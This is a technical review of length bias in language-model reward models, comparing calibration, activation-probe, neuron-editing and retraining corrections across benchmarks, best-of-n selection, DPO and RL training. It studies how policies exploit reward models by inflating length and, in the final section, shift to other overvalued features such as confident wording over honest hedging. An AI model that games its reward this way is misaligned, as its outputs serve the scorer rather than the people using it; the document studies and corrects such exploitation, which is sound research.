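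The same experiment shows that a lower correlation with length isn't enough to make a reward model accurate on the Hard pairs. Duan and colleagues trained a different kind of reward model that builds its score from a few non-negative factors, and its correlation with length on those pairs was only 0.123. Its accuracy on them rose by 2.7 points, to about 36%, while accuracy on the Easy pairs rose by 6.5. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore grew slightly, though it should shrink as a reward model relies less on style. Some of that gap may come from Markdown, which also differs between many of the answers. Duan and colleagues didn't test calibration after training, and there appears to be no published RM-Bench result for LOWESS-calibrated scores.

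RewardBench 2 offers only indirect evidence, because Fein and colleagues used it to check their own length correction, which works inside the reward model instead of on its scores. Mean accuracy over five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa lost 2.2 points and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9, while none of the three Skywork models changed by more than a point. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction does no significant harm, but they allowed a margin of five points, which is more than the whole gain that Huang and colleagues report on the original RewardBench. A LOWESS correction could have a different effect, but these results give no sign that correcting for length makes newer reward models more accurate on a broad benchmark.

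New human judgments would be better evidence than another benchmark of whether calibration improves agreement with human preferences. *RSI Arena* and the study with lawyers both collected such judgments in 2026, but nobody appears to have compared either set with calibrated reward model scores.

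## Best-of-n selection with calibrated scores

Best-of-n selection is a harder test of calibration than ranking language models, because errors on individual answers no longer average out. All n candidates answer the same prompt, so only the within-prompt relationship between score and length can affect the choice. The arbitrary constant C cancels, but it would matter if someone pooled the answers to many prompts and kept those with the highest scores, the case *Poolwise* (2026) examines.

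The pooled correlation between score and length is a poor guide to best-of-n choices. *PIKA* (2025), a paper presenting a synthetic training dataset, examined reward model scores for five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.31, yet the longest answer scored highest on only 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length had no effect.

Selecting the highest score also magnifies small errors. If 64 scores follow a normal distribution, the highest is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If lengths are normally distributed too, a within-prompt correlation of −0.2 between score and length makes the selected answer almost half a standard deviation shorter than average. With two candidates, the same correlation shifts the length by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The top two of 64 scores are also only about 0.4 standard deviations apart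 on average, a third of the average gap between two random answers, so a slightly wrong correction can easily change which answer is selected.

Best-of-n selection also roughly approximates reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues note that drawing one of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(r / β) approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty as n grows. Always taking the top answer corresponds to a β close to zero, where the penalty has little effect on the policy.

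### One experiment with 64 answers per prompt

Huang and colleagues did not test best-of-n selection. The only such test of their method appears to be an experiment in two papers, one by Fein and colleagues and the other by Lamparth and colleagues. The papers share three authors and give the same numbers for the same five reward models, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small policy, generated 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. For each reward model, the researchers fitted a LOWESS curve to the answers to 293 prompts (about 19,000 answers) and applied it to the answers to 512 other prompts. They used a bandwidth of 1/3, three rounds of reweighting and full calibration strength (γ = 1). They then selected each reward model's top answer to each prompt, once by raw score and once by calibrated score, and AlpacaEval's judge compared the two. A length-controlled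 win rate of 50% means calibration made no difference.

They repeated the experiment on GSM8K, using 512 math problems for fitting and 807 for testing, and counted how often the selected solution was correct.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval, raw → calibrated | Length-controlled win rate against raw picks | Within-prompt correlation on GSM8K, raw → calibrated | GSM8K accuracy, raw → calibrated |
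|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.43% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.65% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.07% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.24% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.19% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

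On AlpacaEval, the mean absolute pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the mean absolute within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. All four newer reward models ended with a negative correlation, and for three of them it was further from zero than before calibration. Each figure in the table is an average over prompts, where positive and negative correlations can cancel, so even a value of zero wouldn't show that length has no effect on the choice for a particular prompt.

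Two of the win rates are significantly below 50% (AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B) and two are significantly above it (DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B), by the researchers' test. The test uses the standard error that AlpacaEval reports, which must be below about 0.22 points for 50.43% to count as significant. An ordinary win rate over 512 prompts can have a standard error of up to 2.2 points. The reported error is probably so small because the length-controlled win rate averages a regression's predictions, which vary less between prompts than the judge's verdicts do. All five results may therefore be within the noise.

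The win rates also don't follow the correlations. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest tilt toward short answers and had the highest win rate. Length control may have given its short picks too much credit, as it seems to have done for the concise answers in the study by Hu and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues warn that a shift in the length of the selected answers could by itself change the length-controlled win rate.

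GSM8K avoids this difficulty because a solution is either right or wrong. After calibration, all five within-prompt correlations were positive, and those for the four newer models were further from zero than before. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, or about 29 problems. No other reward model's accuracy changed by more than 0.6 points, or about five problems. Calibration removed nearly all of DeBERTa's strong preference for long solutions, but the model picked slightly fewer correct solutions.

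### Why the errors have opposite signs

After calibration, the newer models favored short answers on AlpacaEval and long ones on GSM8K, probably because score and length are related differently within prompts than between them. Subtracting a straight line fitted to answers pooled across prompts leaves a within-prompt slope with the same sign as β_w − β_b, where β_w is the slope among answers to one prompt and β_b is the slope across the prompts' averages. Subtracting a LOWESS curve should have a similar effect.

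On AlpacaEval, prompts that call for long answers probably also get higher scores, so β_b is larger than β_w and the correction subtracts too much from the scores of long answers. On GSM8K, hard problems need longer solutions and a 1-billion-parameter model gets more of them wrong, so the problems with the longest solutions have the lowest average scores. The pooled trend therefore falls with length, and subtracting it adds points to long solutions. If the trend falls by one point per 100 words, a solution gains half a point over another solution to the same problem by being 50 words longer.

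This explanation is an inference, since neither paper reports the slopes between prompts, but it fits the results for DeBERTa, the only one of the five whose correlation moved closer to zero in both tests. DeBERTa's scores seem to depend mostly on length itself. Its slope would then be about the same within prompts as between them, and the pooled curve would remove roughly the right amount. A poor fit to new prompts is a less likely explanation, because the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval stayed close to zero on prompts not used for fitting.

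Changing the calibration strength γ would help only in some cases. With a linear fit, correction changes the within-prompt slope from β_w to β_w − γ · (pooled slope), which is zero when γ equals β_w divided by the pooled slope. If the two slopes have opposite signs, that γ is negative, and any positive γ makes the within-prompt length dependence worse. AllenAI-Llama-8B on AlpacaEval is probably such a case. It already gave longer answers slightly lower scores within prompts, and subtracting the pooled trend lowered them further. Lamparth and colleagues used only γ = 1 because that setting is meant to remove the pooled dependence.

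### Removing a length direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues compared calibration with their own correction, an activation probe, which works inside the reward model. For each of the 293 fitting prompts, they took the two longest and the two shortest of the 64 answers. They recorded the reward model's last internal representation of each answer, a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The average hidden state of the long answers minus that of the short ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. For a new answer with hidden state h, the correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

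h′ = h − (p · h) p.

The reward model then computes the score from h′. If its final layer is linear, with weights w, the new score is

r′ = r − (w · p)(p · h).

The probe also subtracts a length term from the score, but it measures length by p · h instead of a character count, and the size of the deduction depends on the reward model's weights instead of a regression. Each prompt contributes two long and two short answers, so anything all four share cancels out of p.

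| Reward model, with the probe | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Length-controlled win rate against raw picks | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.005 | 54.42% | −0.005 | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.011 | 46.23% | 0.001 | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.087 | 51.48% | −0.007 | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.032 | 51.69% | −0.008 | 71.9% |
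| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.041 | 51.76% | −0.013 | 65.7% |

The probe brought all five within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval closer to zero, with a mean absolute value of 0.035. Its mean win rate was 51.12%, compared with 49.71% for calibration. On GSM8K, mean accuracy was 62.8% with the probe, 61.2% with calibration and 62.1% with raw scores.

Most of each average difference in accuracy comes from one reward model. DeBERTa's rise from 32.8% to 36.4% produced all of the probe's average gain. The accuracy of the four newer models, which had almost no within-prompt length dependence on GSM8K to begin with, didn't change. AllenAI-Llama-8B's drop accounts for most of calibration's average loss. Removing length dependence evidently doesn't guarantee a better choice, since on AlpacaEval this model did worse with the probe than with calibration, even though the probe brought its correlation with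 length almost to zero.

One direction also doesn't always capture everything that a reward model represents about length. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell long answers from short ones by their hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. The area under the curve (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.996 to 0.509 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, so the smaller model seems to represent length along several directions.

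The probe's developers ran this comparison, and nobody appears to have repeated it independently. They used standard settings for both corrections, but the within-prompt correlation favors the probe, which they built from contrasts within prompts. Calibration differs from the probe both in using only scores and lengths and in being fitted across prompts, so the probe's advantage may come from its within-prompt contrasts and have little to do with its access to activations. The comparison didn't include a LOWESS curve fitted within prompts, which would have separated the two explanations.

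### Replacing the activations of individual neurons

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they computed the rank correlation of each neuron's activation with five features of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fixed the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations at their median activations, so that these neurons no longer distinguish one answer from another. They tuned the number of neurons to edit for each feature on the same examples. The number came to 1.7% of all neurons in one reward model, GRM, and 0.085% in the other, FsfairX.

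One paper compared its intervention with LOWESS calibration on several tasks that involve choosing among answers to the same prompt, though it did not run a best-of-n test. In one task, the reward model picked the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts.

| Measure (Shinoda and colleagues) | FsfairX, raw | FsfairX, LOWESS | FsfairX, neurons | GRM, raw | GRM, LOWESS | GRM, neurons |
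|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, longer answer is better | 95.1% | 93.5% | 95.3% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| RewardBench accuracy, shorter answer is better | 77.9% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 89.3% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, Easy | 88.4% | 59.6% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 86.2% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, Hard | 49.8% | 80.1% | 49.0% | 45.7% | 67.0% | 47.6% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, overall | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 68.0% | 68.9% | 68.6% |
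| Best of five is longer than worst of five | 63.2% | 41.7% | 63.4% | 54.9% | 52.7% | 51.7% |

Calibration overcorrected FsfairX. The raw scores were far more accurate on RM-Bench's Easy pairs than on its Hard pairs, and calibration reversed that gap while leaving overall accuracy the same. The answers selected from sets of five also went from mostly longer to mostly shorter. This supports the finding that a pooled correction can reverse the length preference within prompts, and it comes from researchers who had no part in the best-of-64 experiment, though they too were promoting their own method. For GRM, calibration nearly closed the gap between Easy and Hard, and overall accuracy rose by about a point.

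The split RewardBench results are more favorable to calibration. For FsfairX, the average of the two accuracies rose by about 3.2 points, and a shift toward short answers alone couldn't produce that gain. GRM had almost no length bias on that benchmark, and its average barely changed.

Shinoda and colleagues stress that their intervention avoids the trade-off between pairs with longer and shorter correct answers. For FsfairX, this is mostly because the intervention changed very little. The longer answer won as often as before, and accuracy on the Hard pairs fell slightly.

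### Retraining with a fitted length curve

A correction that changes the reward model's weights can use human preference labels to preserve quality differences that correlate with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* does this with a method called FiMi-RM. The first stage trains an ordinary reward model, and the second trains a small network to predict that model's scores from response length alone. The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens or dips slightly.

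In the third stage, the reward model trains on the sum of the usual Bradley-Terry loss and the absolute correlation, over a batch of answers, between its scores and the network's predictions. Training switches between the reward model and the network every eight steps, so the network's curve is updated as the scores change.

The researchers tested the calibrated scores with best-of-8 selection on two policies, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. GPT-4 compared the selected answers with ordinary answers from the same policy.

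| Reward model used for selection | Qwen: length-controlled / raw win rate | Qwen: characters | Gemma: length-controlled / raw win rate | Gemma: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.3% / 73.8% | 638 | 62.9% / 65.8% | 756 |
| Fixed length penalty | 69.2% / 74.5% | 620 | 62.7% / 65.6% | 712 |
| ODIN (separate outputs for length and quality) | 71.4% / 75.6% | 512 | 63.5% / 65.2% | 684 |
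| FiMi-RM | 72.6% / 76.4% | 543 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 534 |

FiMi-RM selected shorter answers than the standard reward model and still had higher win rates, with and without length control. The gain isn't simply a product of the length adjustment, because it also appears in the raw win rate, even though GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers. However, the improvement over ODIN is small for Qwen, and the paper reports no margins of error for these win rates.

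The second loss term is also a pooled correlation, so training could in principle reduce it by shifting the arbitrary constant C for each prompt, without changing any best-of-n choice. But the selected answers became shorter, so the scores also changed within prompts. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons, averaged over pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, rose from 68.8% to 69.7% for Qwen and from 64.2% to 67.7% for Gemma. The paper doesn't compare these results with LOWESS calibration, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit requires retraining.

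### Fitting the trend within prompts

The obvious remedy for calibration is the prompt-centered fit, which uses only differences among answers to the same prompt. For a straight-line fit, both the scores and the lengths need to be centered. Centering only the scores gives a slope of β_w · V_w / (V_b + V_w), where β_w is the slope within prompts, and V_w and V_b are the variances of length within and between prompts. This slope is too small whenever prompts differ in their average answer length.

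Fitting a curve takes slightly more work, because centering the lengths discards how long the answers are. One solution is to alternate between estimating a constant for each prompt and a curve shared by all prompts. The first step subtracts each prompt's average score from its raw scores and fits LOWESS to what remains. The second step subtracts the curve from the raw scores and recomputes the averages. The two steps repeat until neither the averages nor the curve changes. The final curve contains only the length trend that the prompt constants can't explain.

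In best-of-n selection with 64 answers per prompt, the correlation between length and reward score for a single prompt has a standard error of about 0.13, which is larger than most of the average correlations in the experiment. Slopes fitted separately for each prompt would therefore be mostly noise. A single estimate from 293 prompts would have a standard error below 0.01 if the true correlation were the same for all of them.

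A centered fit would still remove real differences in quality that correlate with length. For example, if longer solutions to a math problem contain mistakes more often, the fit would remove the score penalty they deserve.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a prompt-centered correction, but their best-of-n experiment tests only the pooled one. *ERR+* (2026), a method for training models to reason more briefly, resembles the prompt-centered correction in that it standardizes each answer's length among the answers to the same prompt. It then favors shorter answers using tanh(−k · z), where z is the standardized length and k is preset. The tanh keeps one extremely long answer from dominating the comparison. But *ERR+* sets the size of its adjustment in advance instead of estimating it from reward model scores. Nobody appears to have published a best-of-n test of a length trend fitted within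 prompts, although the existing experiment's 64 scored answers per prompt would be enough to run one.

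## Calibrated scores as a training signal

During training, a small error in the correction can grow as the policy learns to exploit it. Huang and colleagues tested calibrated scores in training with DPO, which uses a fixed set of scored answers. Their method already needs such a set to estimate the length trend.

### The DPO experiment

Huang and colleagues used about 60,000 instructions from UltraFeedback as prompts. They used two policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and two reward models with strong length bias, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 and GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg. They followed the same steps for each of the four combinations.

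1. The reward model scores five of the policy's own answers to each prompt, about 300,000 in all.
2. LOWESS fits one length trend to all of these scores, and γ times the trend comes off each score.
3. For each prompt, the answer with the highest calibrated score becomes the preferred one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.
5. The trained policy answers the AlpacaEval prompts, and the benchmark's judge compares its answers with the baseline's.

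Calibration can affect the result only in step 3, where it can change which two of the five answers form the pair. The table gives the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length in characters for each calibration strength.

| Policy and reward model | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 41.8% / 2,404 | 42.6% / 2,365 | 46.4% / 2,340 | 48.1% / 2,194 | 50.3% / 2,028 | 51.4% / 1,867 |
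| Llama, GRM | 41.0% / 2,438 | 43.5% / 2,375 | 46.4% / 2,303 | 49.8% / 2,194 | 49.6% / 1,986 | 50.5% / 1,858 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 62.8% / 2,365 | 64.0% / 2,321 | 62.7% / 2,570 | 67.6% / 2,028 | 68.9% / 1,725 | 69.5% / 1,798 |
| Gemma, GRM | 63.2% / 2,106 | 67.2% / 2,117 | 67.0% / 1,939 | 67.3% / 1,860 | 68.3% / 1,638 | 70.5% / 1,780 |

Before DPO, Llama had a length-controlled win rate of 23.9% and its answers averaged 1,967 characters. Gemma had a win rate of 47.0% and its answers averaged 1,521 characters. Training on raw scores raised both win rates by about 16 to 18 points and made the answers much longer. Full calibration added another 7 to 10 points. It also left Llama's answers about 5% shorter than before training and Gemma's 17–18% longer.

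Results generally improve as γ increases, but not smoothly. Gemma trained with FsfairX at γ = 0.4 wrote the longest answers in the table and did no better than with raw scores, which looks like noise from a single training run. All four combinations did best at γ = 1, the strongest correction tested, so the optimum could be higher, as it was on RewardBench.

The fixed length penalty achieved most of the gain. It brought Llama with GRM to 48.4% and Gemma with FsfairX to 67.5%, both about two points below full calibration. A gap that small could easily disappear with another random seed. The penalty probably did well here because the five answers to a prompt come from the same policy and are similar in length.

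Huang and colleagues also ran the trained policies on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They report that DPO lowered the average scores, with Gemma falling from 63.7 to 55.3 when the training pairs came from raw FsfairX scores. Both the penalty and calibration made the drop smaller. Most of these benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's preference about length.

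### What the win rates leave open

The main measure in this experiment adjusts for length, as calibration does. Huang and colleagues don't appear to report raw win rates or human ratings of the trained policies, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the shorter answers.

Calibration most likely improved the answers at a given length, but one length-adjusted benchmark can't establish by how much. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the gain in length-controlled win rate, since telling models to be concise lowered that rate in the test by Dubois and colleagues. The measure can overrate very short answers, but the calibrated policies' answers, at around 1,800 characters, are not especially short. The raw win rate could still have fallen if the longer answers contained more useful information.

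*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* also tested its retrained reward models with DPO, using each one to label the better answer in 8,000 existing pairs. The paper reports higher length-controlled win rates and less verbosity. It left out PPO because PPO takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings.

### When the policy moves away from the fitted answers

The DPO experiment used the same answers to fit the trend and to train. In online reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers, which change with each update. Lamparth and colleagues stress that the estimated dependence on a feature is specific to both the reward model and the set of answers. Subtracting a fitted line makes the length coefficient zero on the answers used for fitting, but generally not on the answers the policy writes when trained on the corrected scores.

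The fit can become inaccurate if the policy starts writing answers longer than any in the original batch, because the trend then has to be extrapolated. Suppose raw scores rise by 0.5 points per thousand characters up to 2,500 characters and then level off, and the original batch ends at 2,500. A line extended to 4,000 characters subtracts 0.75 points too much, which discourages long answers more than it should. Holding the correction constant beyond 2,500 characters would be right in this case. But if raw scores keep rising, a constant correction leaves the bonus for extra length in place, and the policy can raise its score by writing more.

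The fit can also become outdated even if the range of lengths stays the same. Early in training, answers of 3,000 characters may come mostly from prompts that need essays, but later the policy may also write 3,000 characters in reply to simple questions. The average score at that length then comes from a different mix of prompts and answer quality, so the old trend no longer matches it.

*MiniMax-M1 (2025)*, the technical report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, describes this problem in practice. The developers found that correcting length bias in their generative reward models before training often failed to prevent the bias during reinforcement learning. They therefore watched for answers that got longer without better task success or deeper reasoning, and made adjustments during training. They also used reward shaping, clipping and normalization to make the policy less sensitive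 to extreme rewards.

### The closest online test

No published PPO or GRPO run appears to regress a preference reward model's scores on length and use the residual as the reward. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO, but with a fixed length penalty. The closest test is in *Unlocking the Critic*, which applies length offsets to a critic's scores on math problems. That critic was trained on correctness instead of human preferences, so the offsets had no human bias toward long answers to remove. The runs also have no KL term to keep the policy near its starting point.

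The researchers fitted the offsets once and varied how much of the resulting curve they applied. They measured the strength of each correction by how much it varied among answers to the same problem, relative to the average score gap between correct and incorrect answers. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems. The starting policy solved 21.2%, and PPO with true correctness labels reached 25.0% at best.

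| Offsets applied | Strength | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35.2% |
| Up to 2,828 tokens, then constant | 16% | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4.2% |
| Up to 3,558 tokens, then constant | 34% | 25.4% | 19.6% | +12.8% |
| At all lengths | 56% | 29.2% | 16.2% | +33.6% |
| At all lengths, with GRPO | 56% | 28.3% | 15.8% | +33.4% |

The full correction gave the highest peak accuracy of any run in the paper, but the policy ended below its starting accuracy. The peaks are noisy because there are only 30 problems, and the runs stopped at different points, from 87 to 257 steps. Still, accuracy fell from its peak in every run.

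Staleness seems to have contributed. The researchers had fitted these offsets only to finished solutions, but by the end of the run with the full correction, 97% of the policy's answers were hitting the 5,120-token limit. The critic also got worse at ranking answers during this run. Its area under the curve fell from 0.968 at step 80 to 0.932 at step 250, while the other runs the researchers checked had no significant decline.

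They remedied this by turning the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward: 1 if the score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Once an answer is over the threshold, a higher score from added length doesn't increase its reward. Average length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps, and accuracy was about the same as with PPO trained on true labels. But the threshold also became less reliable during training. The share of answers it accepted exceeded the share that were correct by 0.5 to 1 percentage points at the start, and by 4.5 to 5.4 points by step 300.

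Preference scores have no such natural threshold, because an answer can be acceptable and still be much worse than another. Fu and colleagues use a softer version of the same idea, a sigmoid reward that flattens as an answer's score rises above the reference's.

### Refitting during training

Refitting the length trend takes little data and little time. *Unlocking the Critic* generates 1,024 answers per training step, and LOWESS got nearly its full benefit on RewardBench from about 300. With eight answers to each prompt, the fit can also be limited to differences between answers to the same prompt. Estimating the trend for such a batch takes a tiny fraction of the roughly seven minutes that one training step took in those experiments.

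Every refit changes the reward. An answer of 1,500 characters with a raw score of 2.0 gets 0.8 when the average at that length is 1.2. If the policy improves until the average is 1.9, the same answer gets 0.1. This does no harm when scores rise equally at all lengths, because the shift cancels between answers to the same prompt. But if the policy learns that about 1,500 characters suits most of its prompts and writes its best answers at that length, the refitted trend peaks there, and subtracting it removes the credit for those better answers. The reward then favors other lengths, and the next refit may reverse this.

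PPO has another problem because it trains a second network to predict the reward, and each refit makes those predictions outdated. GRPO avoids this by comparing each answer with others from the same batch. With either method, the calibrated reward is no longer useful for tracking progress. If a straight line is refitted to each batch with γ = 1, the average calibrated score is always zero, however good the answers become.

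Refitting every few hundred steps, instead of at every step, would keep the reward stable for longer, but the fit would become somewhat outdated between refits. Including older answers in the batch would also help when the policy's answers become too similar in length to show a trend. Both precautions are reasonable, but no published experiment has established how often to refit.

### What group normalization cancels

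GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and converts their rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Any constant shared by all answers to a prompt drops out when the mean is subtracted. A length term doesn't, because the answers differ in length. With a calibrated reward R = r − γ · t(length), the advantage is

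A_i = [(r_i − mean of r) − γ · (t_i − mean of t)] / (standard deviation of R).

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* shows that any length term added to a reward enters the advantage with a fixed weight, even when the answers in a group hardly differ in quality. This applies to both the original length bonus and an error in the correction. If the arbitrary constant C distorted the pooled trend, that distortion remains in t and therefore in the advantages.

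Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small calibration error large, and the effect is greatest when the rewards in a group would otherwise be equal. Suppose a group has four equally good answers, two with 1,000 characters and two with 2,000, and calibration has overcorrected slightly, so that each additional thousand characters lowers the reward by 0.05 points. The rewards differ by only 0.05, but the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. In a group where quality differences give the rewards a standard deviation of 0.5, the same error would shift each advantage by only about 0.05.

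The GRPO run in *Unlocking the Critic* fits this account. It reached its best average accuracy over two math benchmarks after 40 steps, compared with 110 for the run without group normalization. But more than 90% of its answers hit the length limit from step 150 on, versus step 231 for the other run. This is weak evidence because there was only one run of each kind.

GRPO can also change answer length when the reward doesn't depend on length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) points out that spreading an answer's advantage evenly over its tokens gives each token of a short correct answer a larger share than each token of a long one. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 loses 0.005 per token if it has 200 tokens but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones, so longer answers under a calibrated reward don't prove that the calibration failed.

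### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, whereas DPO uses only their order. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by c. Subtracting a length trend also changes how widely the rewards vary, even though it isn't a multiplication, so the same β no longer allows the same amount of movement away from the starting policy.

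If the starting policy's answers to a prompt have normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is s² / (2β²). Singhal and colleagues found a within-prompt correlation of 0.72 between score and length in their WebGPT reward model. Removing a linear trend of that strength removes 52% of the variance, so by this rough calculation, the KL divergence also falls by about half if β is unchanged.

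Comparing raw and calibrated rewards at the same β would then mix two effects, because calibration would both remove the length bonus and keep the policy closer to its starting point. The second effect could make calibration look better or worse than it is. Choosing β separately for each reward, so that both policies end at the same KL divergence from that starting point, would separate the two effects.

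Calibration has the opposite effect with GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which calibration reduces, the remaining quality differences become larger relative to the KL term. In the same example, the standard deviation falls to 69% of its former value, so those differences become about 1.4 times as large. This is equivalent to lowering β by about 30%.

Accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench doesn't reflect any of this, because multiplying all scores by a positive number leaves every ranking unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the reward scale before and after a correction, and testing the correction with best-of-n selection or a short training run.

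### What recent pipelines do instead

Recent training pipelines mostly adjust for length within each group of answers, which avoids stale fits because the comparison uses the policy's current answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) samples 16 answers to each prompt, and a generative reward model scores them on a scale that starts out from 1 to 5. For the reasoning and the final answer separately, the pipeline then computes

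w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

subtracts the group's mean of w, and adds half of the result to the reward. The shortest answer in a group thus gains 0.5 points on the longest for each of the two parts, whether they differ by 50 tokens or 5,000. The shortest reasoning and the shortest final answer each earn a further bonus of 0.5 if the response's score is high enough within its group.

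Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. But NVIDIA's researchers say that most of the growth in length they wanted to stop was in the reasoning, which the reward model didn't see. The result shows that the adjustment saves tokens, but it is weak evidence of how well the adjustment corrects a reward model's length bias.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* multiplies the reward instead of adding a length term:

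new reward = R / (1 + α · length / group's average length).

At the paper's setting of α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A poor answer gains little from being short, because its reward is low to begin with. When the researchers tried additive penalties, policies quickly shortened their answers and lost quality. Overcorrecting the length trend could create the same incentive to shorten answers at the expense of quality. But multiplication only works if rewards are never negative, because shrinking a negative reward would favor long answers, so the paper passes the reward model's scores through a sigmoid.

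The researchers choose the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never falls below its group's mean reward. This protects good answers from the length adjustment, but it doesn't estimate how much the reward model overvalues length.

On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, Qwen3-8B's answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under plain GRPO, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With rescaling, its answers averaged 1,178 tokens and it scored 92.8. On AlpacaEval, the smaller Qwen3-4B's score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 under plain GRPO, while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. With rescaling, its score rose to 44.1 at 859 tokens, so most of the extra length under plain GRPO brought no benefit on that benchmark.

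## Whether optimization moves to other biases

Lamparth and colleagues argue that when a correction removes one feature, such as length, from a reward, training can push the policy toward other features that the reward model also overvalues. They call this reward bias substitution, and their main example is expressed confidence.

Admitting uncertainty takes words, so pressure to be brief discourages it. Reward models already discourage it too. Fein and colleagues prefixed answers with a hedge that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five of their reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, and hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

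### What a linear correction sets to zero

Lamparth and colleagues work with a linear correction. They regress the score on a list of features, such as length and confidence, and subtract only the length term:

corrected score = r − k · length,

where k is the coefficient on length. The regression splits the raw score into k · length, similar terms for the other features, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with all of them. Subtracting k · length leaves everything else in place. A second regression on the same data therefore gives a coefficient of exactly zero for length and the same coefficients as before for the other features.

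The length coefficient can be different on other data. Suppose half the answers used for fitting are hedged and half are confident, with the same spread of lengths in both groups. The reward model adds 0.4 points per thousand characters to hedged answers and 1.0 to confident ones. The fitted coefficient is 0.7, so after the correction the slope is −0.3 among hedged answers and +0.3 among confident ones, which averages to zero. If training then makes nine out of ten answers confident, the average slope becomes 0.9 · 0.3 − 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.24 points per thousand characters, so the same corrected reward favors long answers again.

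If the score is exactly linear in the features, the corrected score has a length coefficient of zero on any data. The correction can still change other features of the policy's answers, because features are correlated. Suppose the starting policy's longer answers also tend to be more hedged. A length bonus then favors hedged answers, so a policy trained without the bonus will sound more confident than one trained with it, even though the reward's coefficient on confidence is the same.

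If the features of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed, the size of this effect has a simple formula. Removing a length coefficient of k changes the trained policy's average confidence by

−k · cov(length, confidence) / β,

and its average true reward by

−k · cov(length, true reward) / β.

Both covariances are those among the starting policy's answers, and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

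### Four outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing two policies with the same starting point and β, one optimized for the raw reward and one for the corrected reward. They compare the policies on true reward and on the other spurious features, meaning features that add nothing to true reward when the rest of the features are held fixed.

- **Success:** true reward rises, and the averages of the other spurious features stay the same.
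- **Success with a side effect:** true reward rises, but another spurious feature changes too.
- **Substitution:** another spurious feature changes, and true reward falls or stays the same.
- **Overcorrection:** true reward falls, and the other spurious features stay the same.

A correction can also leave both true reward and the other features unchanged.

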